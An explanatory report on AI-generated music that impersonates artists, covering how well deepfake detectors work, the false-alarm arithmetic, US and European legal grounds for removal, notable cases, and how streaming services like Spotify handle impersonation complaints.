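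These figures are for a copy that Liu and colleagues trained themselves, so they don't measure Deezer's live service. The copy wrongly flagged 2.0% of human tracks on shorter clips but 0.66% on 30-second clips. A streaming service has the whole song, so its detector might make even fewer of these errors.

The commercial results also call for caution. Resemble AI's tool is mainly for detecting fake speech. Ircam Amplify caught every Suno track in its sample but did badly on tracks from some other generators. All the Suno tracks came from version 3.5 or earlier, so the benchmark doesn't show how well any of the detectors would work on current Suno songs.

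### Music on television

Two studies of broadcast audio show how much detectors depend on clean recordings. In the first, *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (February 2026), López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues simulated television audio. They had Suno continue 476 pieces of human-made background music, which gave them human and AI versions in the same style. They then mixed the music with speech at realistic volumes to make 54.9 hours of audio.

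The best detector had an F1 of 0.611. Another scored 0.276, although it had been 99.97% accurate on clean music. Even almost imperceptible speech lowered the scores by about 10%.

The August 2026 study used 40 hours of real television, half of it with AI music. A network that scored 0.992 on clean tracks scored 0.186 on these recordings. Training it on music mixed with speech raised that score to 0.472. Most errors were missed AI tracks, and the network generally gave human music scores near zero.

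The songs themselves weren't especially hard to recognise, because López-Ayala and colleagues had included an AI track only if five detectors agreed on the clean version. The broadcast conditions made detection difficult, and the recordings' low quality made this a particularly severe test.

Detectors should do much better on Spotify and Deezer than they did on television, because distributors deliver clean, complete songs to those services. The television results are more relevant to TikTok and YouTube, where someone may talk over a few seconds of a fake.

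### 450 false alarms a day

A small error rate can affect many musicians when a service receives a huge number of songs. Suppose a service receives 180,000 tracks a day, half of them AI-made, as Deezer roughly did at its peak in June 2026, and its detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the human ones:

90,000 human tracks × 0.005 = 450 false alarms a day

A detector that mislabels 450 human recordings a day mislabels about 164,000 a year. If it also catches every AI track, it flags 90,450 tracks a day, and 99.5% of those flags are correct, a figure the service could truthfully advertise despite the errors.

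The 0.5% is only an example, but the benchmark results suggest it isn't pessimistic. At the error rates of the retrained copy of Deezer's method, the same service would have 594 false alarms a day with 30-second clips and 1,800 with ten-second clips. If all its human music were as unfamiliar to the detector as the pre-2010 recordings, it would have 5,040 a day.

Human reviewers could correct the mistakes, but they would have to check all 90,450 flags to find the 450 wrong ones. At ten minutes per track, that would take about 15,000 hours a day. A service would more likely wait for musicians to complain, so musicians would have to discover the error and prove that they made their own music.

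A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more AI tracks through. For the August television study, López-Ayala and colleagues set the thresholds of their five detectors so that none wrongly flagged any of 5,000 human tracks. Even with that result, the true error rate could be about 0.06%, which would mean 54 false alarms a day at the imaginary service. It could also be higher, because they chose the thresholds to fit those tracks.

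The share of wrong flags is much higher when the target is rare. If 500 of the 180,000 tracks imitated a famous singer, a tool that caught all 500 but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others would raise 898 false alarms, and 64% of its flags would be wrong. The number 500 is invented, but impersonations of stars are surely much rarer than AI music in general, so a tool that looks for them needs a far lower false-alarm rate to be as trustworthy as one that detects any AI music.

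### Songs that people and AI make together

Detectors usually give one answer for a whole track, which suits a fully AI-generated song better than a song made partly with AI. A songwriter might use AI for the drums, a backing vocal or a rough demo. Ben might play every instrument and use AI only to turn his voice into Dunn's.

MUSEBENCH includes 9,887 human recordings that an AI model remade to make the kinds of improvements musicians suggested. ResNet18 detected the AI involvement in all of these tracks, while the copy of Deezer's method missed 36.8% of them. Ircam Amplify, tested on a smaller sample, missed 39.6%.

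All the sound in these remixes had passed through a generator, whereas Ben's version would have a converted vocal over instruments he really played. The vocoder that produces the vocal can leave traces like a decoder's, but the guitar and drums might cover them. Separating the vocal before running the detector might help, though separation also adds faults. None of the four studies tested songs made this way, which may be one of the most convincing ways to imitate a star.

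Dugelay and colleagues warn that labelling every work either "human" or "AI" could unfairly penalise legitimate works that combine the two. They recommend that people review a detector's scores before anyone enforces a rule, and that services explain which uses of AI they flag.

In a survey that Deezer published in November 2026, 80% of respondents agreed that services should label AI-assisted music as well as fully AI-generated tracks. Detectors cannot reliably find every song made with some AI, so these labels would depend partly on what musicians disclose, and impersonators have no reason to disclose it honestly.

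### Matching a voice to a singer

Singer-matching software checks whether a recording sounds like a particular artist. Like voice-conversion software, it can isolate the vocal and summarise its timbre as a list of numbers. It then compares this list with lists made from the artist's genuine recordings, and reports a match if they are close enough.

A good clone of Dunn should match, since the conversion is meant to imitate her timbre, but so should every real song she has released. The software therefore can't distinguish Dunn from her clone without more information, such as a result from an AI-music detector or a list of the recordings her label has delivered.

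A poor clone may not match any singer, so the 2025 study *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* first filters out fakes that fail to reproduce the singer's voice. A second model, trained only on genuine recordings, then identifies the singer in the rest. This order makes sense for a label, because a fake that nobody recognises as Dunn is unlikely to harm her much.

Resemblance is also a matter of degree. Software could measure how close the voice in "I Run" is to Jorja Smith's, but someone would still have to decide how close is too close. An unknown singer who naturally sounds like Dunn would have good reason to object to an automatic rule.

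Checking every upload against every famous singer would also multiply the chances of error. Comparing 180,000 tracks a day with 1,000 singers takes 180 million comparisons. If only one in a million produced a false match, there would be 180 false matches every day.

Checking is much easier when someone uploads a song to an existing artist's page, since the service only has to compare the new vocal with that artist's earlier recordings. This might have caught "Riding High", which Emanuel Maiberg put on Lathe of Heaven's page, because its singer sounded nothing like the band's. It would also work on songs with a human singer, which an AI-music detector would ignore.

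The check wouldn't always work. It couldn't be used on the fake Nat Adderley track, because Adderley played the trumpet, and it would be of little use for a producer like Mark Ronson. A genuine song could also fail the check if a band had hired a guest singer or replaced its own. After a mismatch, it would be better to ask the artist about the song before publishing it than to reject it automatically.

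### What companies say about their tools

Deezer says its live detector recognises music from the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and can add others when it has examples to learn from. It also reports "significant progress" on recognising generators that are new to the detector. Wendel writes that the tool detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. That total reflects how widely Deezer uses the detector, but readers can't tell from it how many of the flags were wrong.

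In June 2026 Deezer released a free version of its AI music detector, which checks playlists from about 20 streaming services (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms*, Reuters). Deezer also licenses the technology to other organisations, including Sacem, the French royalty agency, so it has a commercial interest in the detector's reputation.

Deezer reported in November that 57% of people had fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The 57% figure is much more convincing if Deezer's detector wrongly flags about 0.01% of human songs than if it flags 0.5%. Someone with 200 human songs and no AI music would have a 2% chance of at least one false alarm at the lower rate, but a 63% chance at the higher one.

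Labels and distributors can buy or build other tools. Liu and colleagues mention AI Radar, from the French music company Believe. Music Business Worldwide has reported that it is 98% accurate, but a single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed fakes from false alarms. If the tool wrongly flagged 2% of human tracks, the imaginary service would have 1,800 false alarms a day.

Another company, Audible Magic, promotes Version ID as a tool for finding cover songs, live performances and AI clones. Tools for finding covers generally compare features such as melody and harmony, which stay similar when someone performs a song again. They could help find a clone of Dunn's voice singing one of Dunn's hits. "Late Trains" is a new song, so there is no original to match it with.

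Sony doesn't appear to have named the tools it uses to search for fakes. MusicRadar and the music site mxdwn both report that the search was largely manual in 2025. Sony has invested in detection companies, but that doesn't show which products its staff use now, or how often people check the results before sending a removal request.

Sony Music's parent company, Sony Group, has developed a tool that can identify copyrighted music in AI-generated tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide. This might help songwriters claim payment. But a song could borrow from many writers without sounding like any of Sony's singers, so a match would not by itself show that a voice had been faked.

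### Is it "very simple to fix"?

Victoria Oakley of IFPI made this remark about checks at upload. She also called identifying and labelling AI material "absolutely the next critical challenge", so she may not have meant that the whole problem was simple.

She has a good case when it comes to ordinary AI music. Distributors supply clean files, and Spotify takes days to process them, which leaves plenty of time for a scan. In MUSEBENCH, the copy of Deezer's method took 0.063 milliseconds per track on a powerful graphics processor, or about 11 seconds for 180,000 tracks. The slowest detector would have needed about 13 minutes. Deezer already scans its deliveries, so other large services could presumably do the same.

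Detection is a weaker fix against people who try to avoid it. Several detectors failed badly on altered audio, and others failed on music from unfamiliar generators. Services would have to continually retrain their detectors and handle complaints from musicians whose work was wrongly flagged, though a large company could manage this.

Detecting that a song is AI-made doesn't establish that it impersonates an artist. Maiberg made "Riding High" with Udio, and a good detector might well have recognised it as AI-made. But a service that accepts AI music would have had no reason to reject it, because the result wouldn't show whether the band had released it. A human soundalike would pass the same scan. To stop either one, a service needs evidence about the artist. It could compare the song with the artist's earlier vocals or, more simply, ask the artist whether the song is theirs.

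Any check at upload also depends on how many companies use it, because if one distributor rejects "Late Trains", Ben can take it to another. In September 2026, IFPI brought together distributors and labels, including CD Baby, Sony and Universal, in an initiative against streaming fraud. *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams* (Houghton, 2026) reports that some key players had not yet joined.

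## On what legal grounds can Sony demand removal?

Sony's grounds for removal depend on what a deepfake song copies. If the song contains part of a Sony recording, Sony can use copyright law, which has an established takedown procedure. If it only imitates a singer's voice, Sony has to rely on the singer's own rights, which vary from place to place, or on the services' rules against impersonation. Sony's published totals don't separate its requests by legal ground.

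### A voice is not a copyrighted work

Copyright protects works that somebody has created and fixed in some form, such as a song, a recording or a photograph. Carla Dunn's voice isn't such a work, so copying the voice alone doesn't infringe copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) describes a voice as the product of biology and environment and, for a performer, of training and talent.

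The copyright in Dunn's recordings doesn't fill this gap. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, as published on the legal website Justia, limits that copyright to the actual sounds on the recording. It doesn't extend to another recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the original. If Ben hired an impressionist to sing "Late Trains", his recording wouldn't infringe the copyright in any of Dunn's recordings.

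An AI clone is a harder case because of the word "independent". Ben's software needs recordings of Dunn, and the Copyright Office thinks that feeding copyrighted works into a system to make a replica may infringe the rights in those works. Sony could argue that the new vocal isn't independent of the recordings used to make it. Ben could reply that his file contains none of Dunn's actual sounds. Even if he or the software's developer copied her albums illegally, the finished song wouldn't automatically infringe.

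Copyright is more useful when a fake copies something besides the voice:

| What Ben copies | Who can object | The limits of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a Dunn recording, such as a backing track or a sampled shout | The owner of the recording, usually her label | The copied sounds have to be in the fake |
| The words or melody of an existing song | The songwriter or music publisher | US law generally lets people release cover versions if they pay the songwriter's royalty |
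| A photograph from one of her albums | The photographer, or whoever bought the rights | The service could delete the picture and keep the song |

"Late Trains" has new words and a new melody. If Ben also used his own backing track and cover image, Sony would have no copied material to identify.

### How a copyright notice works

Section 512 of the Copyright Act gives online services a "safe harbour". A service that stores material for its users doesn't have to pay damages for their infringements if it meets certain conditions, including the prompt removal of infringing material when a copyright owner complains. The official text, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, requires a notice to include:

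- the signature of the copyright owner or an authorised representative
- the work that somebody has allegedly infringed
- the material to remove, with enough information for the service to find it
- the sender's contact details
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that nobody authorised the use
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner

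The threat of perjury applies only to the sender's claim of authority, so a label that misjudges whether a song infringes doesn't commit perjury by sending a notice.

The service must then act "expeditiously", but the law doesn't set a deadline in days. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a guide for the public, explains that larger services should generally act faster than smaller ones and that compliance is voluntary. A service that ignores a valid notice risks losing its protection from damages, but the copyright owner has to go to court to force a removal.

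After taking the song down, the service has to tell the uploader, who can send a counter-notice. To send one, Ben would have to give his name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and state under penalty of perjury that he believed the removal was a mistake. The service would then have to restore the song after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sued him first. Most impersonators would presumably rather lose a song than identify themselves. For an honest musician, two or three weeks offline could ruin the release of a single.

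A copyright owner can also ask a court clerk to order the service to identify the uploader. The request must include a valid copyright notice, so a short sample in a fake could help Sony remove the song and identify its uploader.

Anyone who knowingly makes an important false claim in a notice is liable for the damage, including the other side's legal fees. The word "knowingly" makes this difficult to prove. According to the Copyright Claims Board's *Misrepresentation Claim*, a musician has to show, among other things, that the sender knew the statement was false, that the service relied on it and that the musician suffered harm. An honest mistake doesn't meet this test, even if it seriously harms the musician. The board is a small-claims alternative to federal court for disputes of up to $30,000.

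This procedure fits some deepfake songs poorly. The safe harbour covers material stored "at the direction of a user". That clearly includes a video someone uploads to YouTube, but less clearly a song that a distributor supplies to Spotify under a contract.

A bigger problem is that only copyright owners and their representatives can send these notices. The Copyright Office's guide gives the example of people in photographs that somebody else took. They usually can't send a copyright notice and have to rely on privacy law, publicity law or the website's own terms. Dunn is in the same position if a fake copies only her voice. If Sony sent a notice knowing that it owned nothing in the song, it could be liable for making a false claim.

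### Midler, Waits and the right of publicity

In the United States, the right of publicity gives people control over the commercial use of their identity. A federal appeals court first used the term in 1953, in a case between two companies over the right to publish people's photographs. Most states now recognise the right, but what it covers varies by state.

The best-known case about an imitated voice is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford had licensed a song for a car advertisement, but Bette Midler hadn't agreed to take part, so the advertisement used a singer who sounded like her. Midler had no copyright claim, but the court allowed her to sue under California law. It held that companies that deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product "have appropriated what is not theirs". Tom Waits won a similar case against the snack company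 Frito-Lay in 1992.

Dunn would meet most of the conditions in *Midler*, since she is a professional with a well-known voice and Ben imitated it on purpose. *Midler* also requires that he did so to sell a product, and it is uncertain whether he did. Ford used its imitation to sell cars, whereas Ben's is part of the product itself. *Midler* didn't decide whether the law covers a soundalike single, though it would be strange if it protected Dunn from a soundalike in a car advertisement and not from that. Many state laws apply only to advertising, merchandise and other commercial uses.

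The right of publicity varied widely by state, according to the Copyright Office's July 2024 survey of state law. Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina had no such right. Some states protected only voices with commercial value. Ohio's law covered only people who lived or had lived there, while Washington's covered everyone.

Protection for dead singers also varies by state, lasting 20 years after death in Virginia, 70 in California and 100 in Indiana. In Tennessee it can last for ever if somebody keeps using the right commercially. Under California's rule, Michael Jackson's estate would have protection until 2079, while an estate in another state might have none.

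Even laws on digital replicas may not cover a fake song. As of 2024, New York's law covered dead performers in scripted films and live musical performances. Louisiana's covered living performers in scripted films and live drama. Both states also exempted independent recordings that merely imitate a voice, apparently to avoid a conflict with Section 114(b). Ben could have released "Late Trains" without breaking either law.

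The Copyright Office thinks those exemptions were unnecessary, because Section 114(b) limits copyright and doesn't stop states from protecting voices. A federal appeals court took the same view in *Midler* and the Waits case. A federal court in Michigan ruled the other way in 2008, in a suit by the band The Romantics over an imitation of their sound in a video game. That claim was more about the sound of one song than the band's sound in general, so it isn't closely comparable to a claim over a cloned voice. Industry bodies told the Office in 2023 that they knew of no ruling on this question in a case involving AI.

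### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

The most useful state law for Sony is Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, passed in 2024. It added simulated voices to the state's right of publicity. It also extended the law beyond advertising to the unauthorised publication, performance, distribution or transmission of a person's voice, so Dunn wouldn't have to show that Ben was using her voice to sell something else.

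The right of publicity belongs to the singer, so a label needs permission or a contract to enforce it. Recording contracts commonly let the label use an artist's name and picture to promote the music, but that permission doesn't clearly include the right to sue impersonators. The Tennessee act lets a label with an exclusive recording contract bring the case itself.

A streaming service's liability often depends on what it knows. Courts have held companies responsible for another party's violation of publicity rights when the companies knew about it and gave substantial help. They have excused companies that acted as "mere conduits". A removal request is therefore useful even when the copyright procedure doesn't apply, because the service can no longer say it was unaware of the fake.

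The service may have another defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but courts disagree about whether it covers state publicity rights. This uncertainty may be one of the loopholes that Dennis Kooker complained about to senators in 2023.

### The name on the recording

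The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, prohibits false claims about who made or endorsed a product. Dunn could sue under it if Ben released "Late Trains" under her name, even if the voice didn't resemble hers. She would have to show that he used her identity commercially and was likely to confuse people.

That should be fairly easy for a star with a fake single on her official page. A little-known singer would find it harder, because most federal courts require evidence that consumers know who the person is. Ormella might have that problem with a US claim because her audience, though large enough to exploit, was small.

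Some artists are trying to strengthen their position by filing trademarks based on their voices, according to the Vermont radio station 98.1 JJR's *Sony Music Seeks Removal of 260,000 AI Deepfakes*. A trademark identifies the source of particular goods, so registering a short spoken phrase wouldn't necessarily give a singer control over her voice as a whole. Courts have treated pictures similarly. In 1981, a judge rejected the idea that Elvis Presley's image as a whole was a trademark, but thought that one picture of him singing in a jumpsuit probably was.

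The possible grounds for removing "Late Trains" depend on which version Ben releases:

| Version | Copyright in Dunn's recordings | Right in her voice | Right in her name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice, released as Carla Dunn | Only if it contains her recordings | Yes, where the law covers imitation | Yes |
| Cloned voice, released as Ben | Only if it contains her recordings | Yes, where the law covers imitation | Probably not |
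| Ordinary AI voice, released as Carla Dunn | No | No | Yes |

Sony could also ask a service to enforce its own rules, without relying on any of these rights. A service can generally remove a song that breaks its terms, even if the song is legal. Distributors also have contracts with their customers. Ben would break his contract with DistroKid if he falsely ticked the box stating that he wasn't using anyone else's name without approval. Breach of a service's rules is probably the simplest ground for removing most fakes, but the service decides how to interpret those rules and how quickly to act.

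### "Heart on My Sleeve"

In April 2023 an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter977 released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song with AI vocals resembling Drake and the Weeknd. The Copyright Office reports that it drew more than 15 million views on social media and 600,000 listens on Spotify. Neither singer had known about it. Universal Music Group, the parent of their label, sent takedown notices to several platforms on 17 April, and the song soon disappeared from the main services.

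Universal didn't own the song, and copyright didn't protect the two voices. But the track opened with a "producer tag", a short spoken phrase that Metro Boomin puts on his recordings. The Verge reported that this tag may have given Universal its copyright claim on YouTube, which asks complainants to identify the infringing part of a video. Universal reportedly couldn't use YouTube's automatic matching system for the song as a whole, so it had to report copies by hand.

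If Universal based its claim on the tag, the claim covered only a few seconds of borrowed speech, not the imitation of two world-famous voices. Ghostwriter977 could have removed the tag and released the song again, leaving Universal to rely on publicity rights or the platforms' rules.

The law professor Jennifer Rothman told the Copyright Office that Drake and the Weeknd would have "straightforward lawsuits" under state publicity law if they could find a court with jurisdiction. A false endorsement claim seems weaker to me than one over their voices.

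 The song carried Ghostwriter977's name, so listeners could see that somebody else had released it.

### "I Run"

Some listeners mistook the voice on Haven's 2025 dance hit "I Run" for Jorja Smith's. The Orchard, a Sony-owned distributor that works with Smith, sent removal requests, as did the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the big US labels. They alleged that the song misrepresented another artist and therefore violated copyright.

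The second part of that argument is doubtful because misleading people about who is singing isn't copyright infringement, though it may violate publicity or trademark law. Haven denied imitating Smith. Harrison Walker's #jorjasmith hashtag would better support a claim about her name, since it linked her to a song she had nothing to do with.

The requests worked anyway. The song was gone from Spotify by 12 November, two weeks after its release, and from most other services by 18 November. Spotify cited its own rules, saying it "strictly prohibits artist impersonation". Billboard kept the song off its main US chart because of the dispute.

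Haven released a new version with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, on 21 November, and it reached number nine in Britain. Replacing the vocal had evidently resolved the services' objection, although the words and melody were the same. Smith's label, FAMM, wasn't satisfied and began seeking royalties and compensation in December. The case shows that a label can get a song removed without first settling whether it is illegal. This makes fakes easier to remove, but it is worrying for singers who happen to sound like someone famous.

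### The NO FAKES Act

A proposed federal law would give Americans a right in their voice and likeness wherever they live. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). The bill then went to the full Senate (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). To become law, it would have to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. If that doesn't happen before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

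The NO FAKES Act would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed hadn't licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Sony could then base removal requests on the voice itself, without having to find a copied sample. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), published five days before the committee vote, reported that platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints.

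The Copyright Office argued for such a law in 2024, after receiving about a thousand comments. Its main argument was that people can now make and spread replicas too quickly for a patchwork of state laws, which makes a singer's protection depend on whether she lives in Tennessee or North Carolina. The Office also wanted the law to cover everyone, since deepfakes can harm people who aren't famous too. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, made the same argument, saying that "students and everyday Americans" needed protection along with artists, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026).

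A new right could also cause conflict between artists and labels. If singers could sell their voice rights outright, a young musician might sign them away in a first recording contract. The Office therefore recommended that people be able to license these rights but not transfer them permanently. Sony and its artists both want to stop impersonators, but they may disagree about who should control an authorised AI version of an artist's voice.

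### Parodies, tributes and soundalikes

The main objection to a voice right is that it could suppress legitimate speech. A comedian might clone a pop star's voice to mock her, and a documentary might recreate a dead singer's voice to read his letters. A few senators raised free-speech concerns about the NO FAKES Act but expected to resolve them before the full Senate voted, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

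One solution is to list the permitted uses. A 2023 draft of the act exempted news, documentaries, biographical works, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. The Copyright Office preferred to have courts weigh the circumstances of each case, because a fixed list can be too broad. For example, a blanket exemption for documentaries might protect one that used a cloned voice to deceive viewers. But a list would be easier for an employee at a streaming service to apply, since they may have minutes to decide a case that a court would have months to weigh.

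Tributes are harder to protect than parodies. A fan's clearly labelled recording of an AI Freddie Mercury singing somebody else's song deceives nobody, but it isn't satire or commentary either. Under the 2023 draft, a disclaimer was no defence, so the fan would probably have needed permission from Mercury's estate. Supporters of the law could reasonably reply that the estate should decide whether Mercury "performs" a new song, but that goes beyond preventing deception.

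Human tribute acts and natural soundalikes face less legal risk, at least on paper. The Copyright Office wanted the right to cover only realistic digital replicas, and only when the distributor knew the replica was unauthorised. A singer whose natural voice resembles Dunn's wouldn't be making a replica. The Office also decided against protecting artistic style, so Ben could still write a piano ballad that sounded like one of Dunn's and sing it in his own voice.

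Services can't use singer-matching software to distinguish an AI imitation from a recording by someone who naturally sounds like the artist. That singer could have to prove that she sang her own song, even if she was within her rights.

### The cost of removing the wrong song

Experience with copyright notices suggests that mistakes would be common. EFF (2020), a digital-rights group that campaigns against excessive takedowns, cited a study of automated notices in which 4.2%, or nearly 4.5 million requests, concerned material that clearly didn't match the copyrighted work. In another 7.3%, the use may have been lawful. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reported that about 10% of the notices it received were formally complete but targeted clear fair uses or material copyright didn't cover, or contained clear misrepresentations.

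If 4.2% of Sony's 260,000 requests were wrong, about 11,000 would be mistakes. That figure is only an illustration, since Sony can check a song with the artist before it complains. But imitated voices also leave more room for error than copied recordings, which either match the original or don't, because people can sincerely disagree about whether a singer sounds like Jorja Smith.

Penalties can lead services to remove more lawful songs if they punish only the failure to remove unlawful ones. Suppose a service thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that leaving a song up will cost it $750,000. The expected cost is $75, as much as a rights holder earns from 15,000 plays at half a cent each. Removing the song costs the service almost nothing, so it would make financial sense to remove most songs that anyone complained about, including many that were probably lawful.

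Supporters of removal can point out that leaving fakes up also harms people, and that a fake can do most of its damage within days. A fair system could remove suspected fakes quickly, provided it also restored wrongly removed songs quickly and penalised careless complaints. The existing copyright procedure is much better at removing songs quickly than at restoring them quickly or penalising careless complaints.

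### Britain, Denmark and the European Union

British law has no general right of publicity, so Harry Styles would probably have to rely on "passing off", a claim against people who misrepresent their goods as someone else's. He would need to show that he had a reputation with the public, that the fake misled people, and that it harmed him. A counterfeit single on his official page fits this description well, but an openly labelled AI song in his voice doesn't because it misleads nobody.

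The British government dropped its plan for AI training in March 2026, but this gave singers no new right in their voices. Even on training, Victoria Oakley of IFPI said only that the government had decided to "pause and think again", according to The Ghana Report.

Denmark's government proposed a more direct remedy in 2025. It would amend the country's copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face or voice, with exceptions for satire and parody. The protection would continue for 50 years after death. Like the NO FAKES Act, the proposal treats the imitation itself as the wrong, whether or not it deceives anyone.

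Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The version adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date and allows less intrusive disclosure for creative works. The rule helps with Kooker's demand for labels, but doesn't by itself give Sony grounds to have a labelled song removed.

### The lawsuits against Suno and Udio

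Sony's lawsuits against Suno and Udio allege that the companies copied its recordings to train their models. That claim doesn't depend on whether users impersonated Sony's artists or on what the resulting songs sound like. A company could break the law in training even if the songs its generator produces resemble nobody's, and a user could still imitate an artist with a generator trained only on licensed music.

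Suno and Udio's main defence is fair use, a US rule that permits some unauthorised uses of copyrighted works. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. Sony can argue that the generated songs compete with the recordings used to train the models. The companies can argue that their models learn general patterns from music and produce something new.

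Sony sued Udio again on 20 July 2026 over more than 30,000 recordings, The News International reports. The judge in the first case had refused to let Sony expand it, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. On 18 September, Sony and Universal filed their second case against Suno, over 60,202 recordings.

US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, with the highest awards reserved for deliberate infringement. If every recording in the second Suno case qualified, the total would be between about $45 million and $9 billion. Suno therefore has a strong reason to consider settling even if it expects to win.

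A victory for Sony wouldn't remove any fakes from Spotify, though it might make the generators more expensive or lead their makers to accept stricter controls. Impersonation wouldn't become legal if Sony lost, because publicity and trademark rights don't depend on how someone trained a model.

### What Sony is willing to license

By September 2026, Sony was the only major label without a licensing deal with either Suno or Udio, according to The News International. It is still willing to work with AI companies, and has an agreement with KLAY and plans with Spotify. Kevin Kelleher, Sony Music's chief operating officer, said that companies should develop generative AI "in a responsible and ethical way" and described licensing partnerships as the foundation of good policy.

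He made these remarks when Sony joined the Alliance for Responsible Innovation in the Arts & Media, five days after the second Suno lawsuit. The coalition began in June 2026 under Victoria Furniss, a former executive at Netflix and Warner Bros. Its members include large copyright owners such as Disney, the BBC and *The New York Times*, as well as the software company Adobe. Furniss has said the coalition doesn't want to slow AI development.

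Sony's lobbying and lawsuits serve the same commercial aim. If AI companies need permission to use recordings and voices, Sony can sell that permission as well as refuse it. This helps explain why Sony supports new rights that would reach well beyond fraudulent songs, though it doesn't make the company's complaints about impersonation less valid.

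## What do streaming services do about impersonation?

Streaming services mostly deal with impersonation after somebody complains, and they may take a fake off the artist's page without deleting it. Spotify now lets every artist review releases that carry their name, but the artist has to turn the feature on and watch for its alerts.

### After a complaint

If Carla Dunn's manager finds "Late Trains" on her page, the usual first step is to file a form for misplaced music. A fan who spots the fake can't file it, because both Spotify and Apple Music require access to the artist's verified page, according to *My artist profile has incorrect content*, a 2024 help page from the distributor Notadist. On Spotify, the manager logs in to Spotify for Artists, where musicians manage their pages, selects "Another artist's music is on my profile" and pastes in links to the song.

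Spotify has another form for illegal content. *Zo bescherm je je Spotify-profiel tegen AI-fakes* (Hans, 2026) recommends this form for deliberate AI fakes and the misplaced-music form for artists who share a name. If someone picks the wrong form, Spotify may move a fake instead of deleting it. Dunn's label could also send a copyright notice if the fake copied something the label owned.

The login shows that the complaint comes from Dunn's team, but it doesn't prove that the song is fake. A manager could use the same form against a genuine recording during a quarrel with a former label or bandmate. The service can look up which distributor delivered the song and ask about it, but if the song is fake, this means relying on the company that accepted it.

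Fake songs took six weeks to come off the Spotify page of The Sweet Enoughs, the musician Paul Bender's band, and then reappeared on a new Spotify page with the same name, according to The Needle Drop's *Massive Problem on Spotify*. Si Jay Gould of the band's label, Wondercore Island, said that Spotify had apologised for the distress and suggested a mapping issue, the industry's term for an honest mix-up. The songs were still on the band's pages on other services, and Gould expected to have to pay lawyers to send trademark notices about the new Spotify pages.

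The Sun Daily's *Musicians warn of AI impersonators uploading fake tracks to streaming platforms* (2025) reports that the platforms removed the fakes at Bender's request. Spotify took them off the band's page, but the songs were still on the service when Gould described the case.

A song can keep earning money after it moves to another page because its royalties go to the account that delivered it. Moving "Late Trains" wouldn't stop Ben from getting paid. Deleting the song would end its income, but recovering past royalties would take another step, such as the distributor freezing Ben's account before he withdrew the money. Spotify's instructions for artists don't cover past royalties or penalties for the uploader. Anthony Fantano, who runs The Needle Drop, asked why nobody was punishing the people responsible.

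### From a day to eight weeks

Bender and the folk singer Emily Portman waited between 24 hours and eight weeks for streaming services to remove the fake music. Spotify took six weeks in Bender's case.

Other cases fall within the same range. Benedict Cork got the AI version of his song removed after a few days. The fake Benny Green EP was still on Spotify a week after he asked for help. "I Run" left Spotify two weeks after its release, after a Sony-owned distributor and the American labels' trade body demanded its removal. That period is counted from the song's release, not from the first complaint, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. These musicians also got press attention, which may have sped up the services' response.

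The longer a fake stays up, the more it can earn. If the one on Ormella's page had kept getting a thousand plays a day at half a cent each, it would have earned $5 if removed after 24 hours and $280 if removed after eight weeks. Interest in most fakes would probably fade well before eight weeks. But even a day might be too long for an artist with an album coming out, because her keenest fans would hear the fake in that time.

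### Artist Profile Protection, step by step

Spotify announced Artist Profile Protection on 24 March 2026, six days after Sony gave its figure of 135,000. The feature was in testing until 17 November, when Spotify opened it to all registered artists, according to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Spotify ermöglicht Künstler:innen mehr Kontrolle über ihr Profil*. It is free, and Spotify's instructions explain how it works. In Dunn's case, the steps would be:

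1. Someone with administrator or editor access to Dunn's page turns the feature on. The default setting is called "Review releases".
2. Ben's distributor delivers "Late Trains" with Dunn listed as the artist, and Spotify notifies her team.
3. Her team finds the song in a review list and checks which company delivered it.
4. If they select "Remove", the song loses her name, stays off her page and doesn't count towards her statistics or her listeners' recommendations.
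5. If they do nothing, the song comes out on schedule under her name. They then have 28 days to remove it from her page.

The feature covers main artists, guest artists and remixers, as well as composers, conductors and orchestras on classical releases. Artists can't use it to correct typos or wrong artwork. They have to contact Spotify to reverse a decision.

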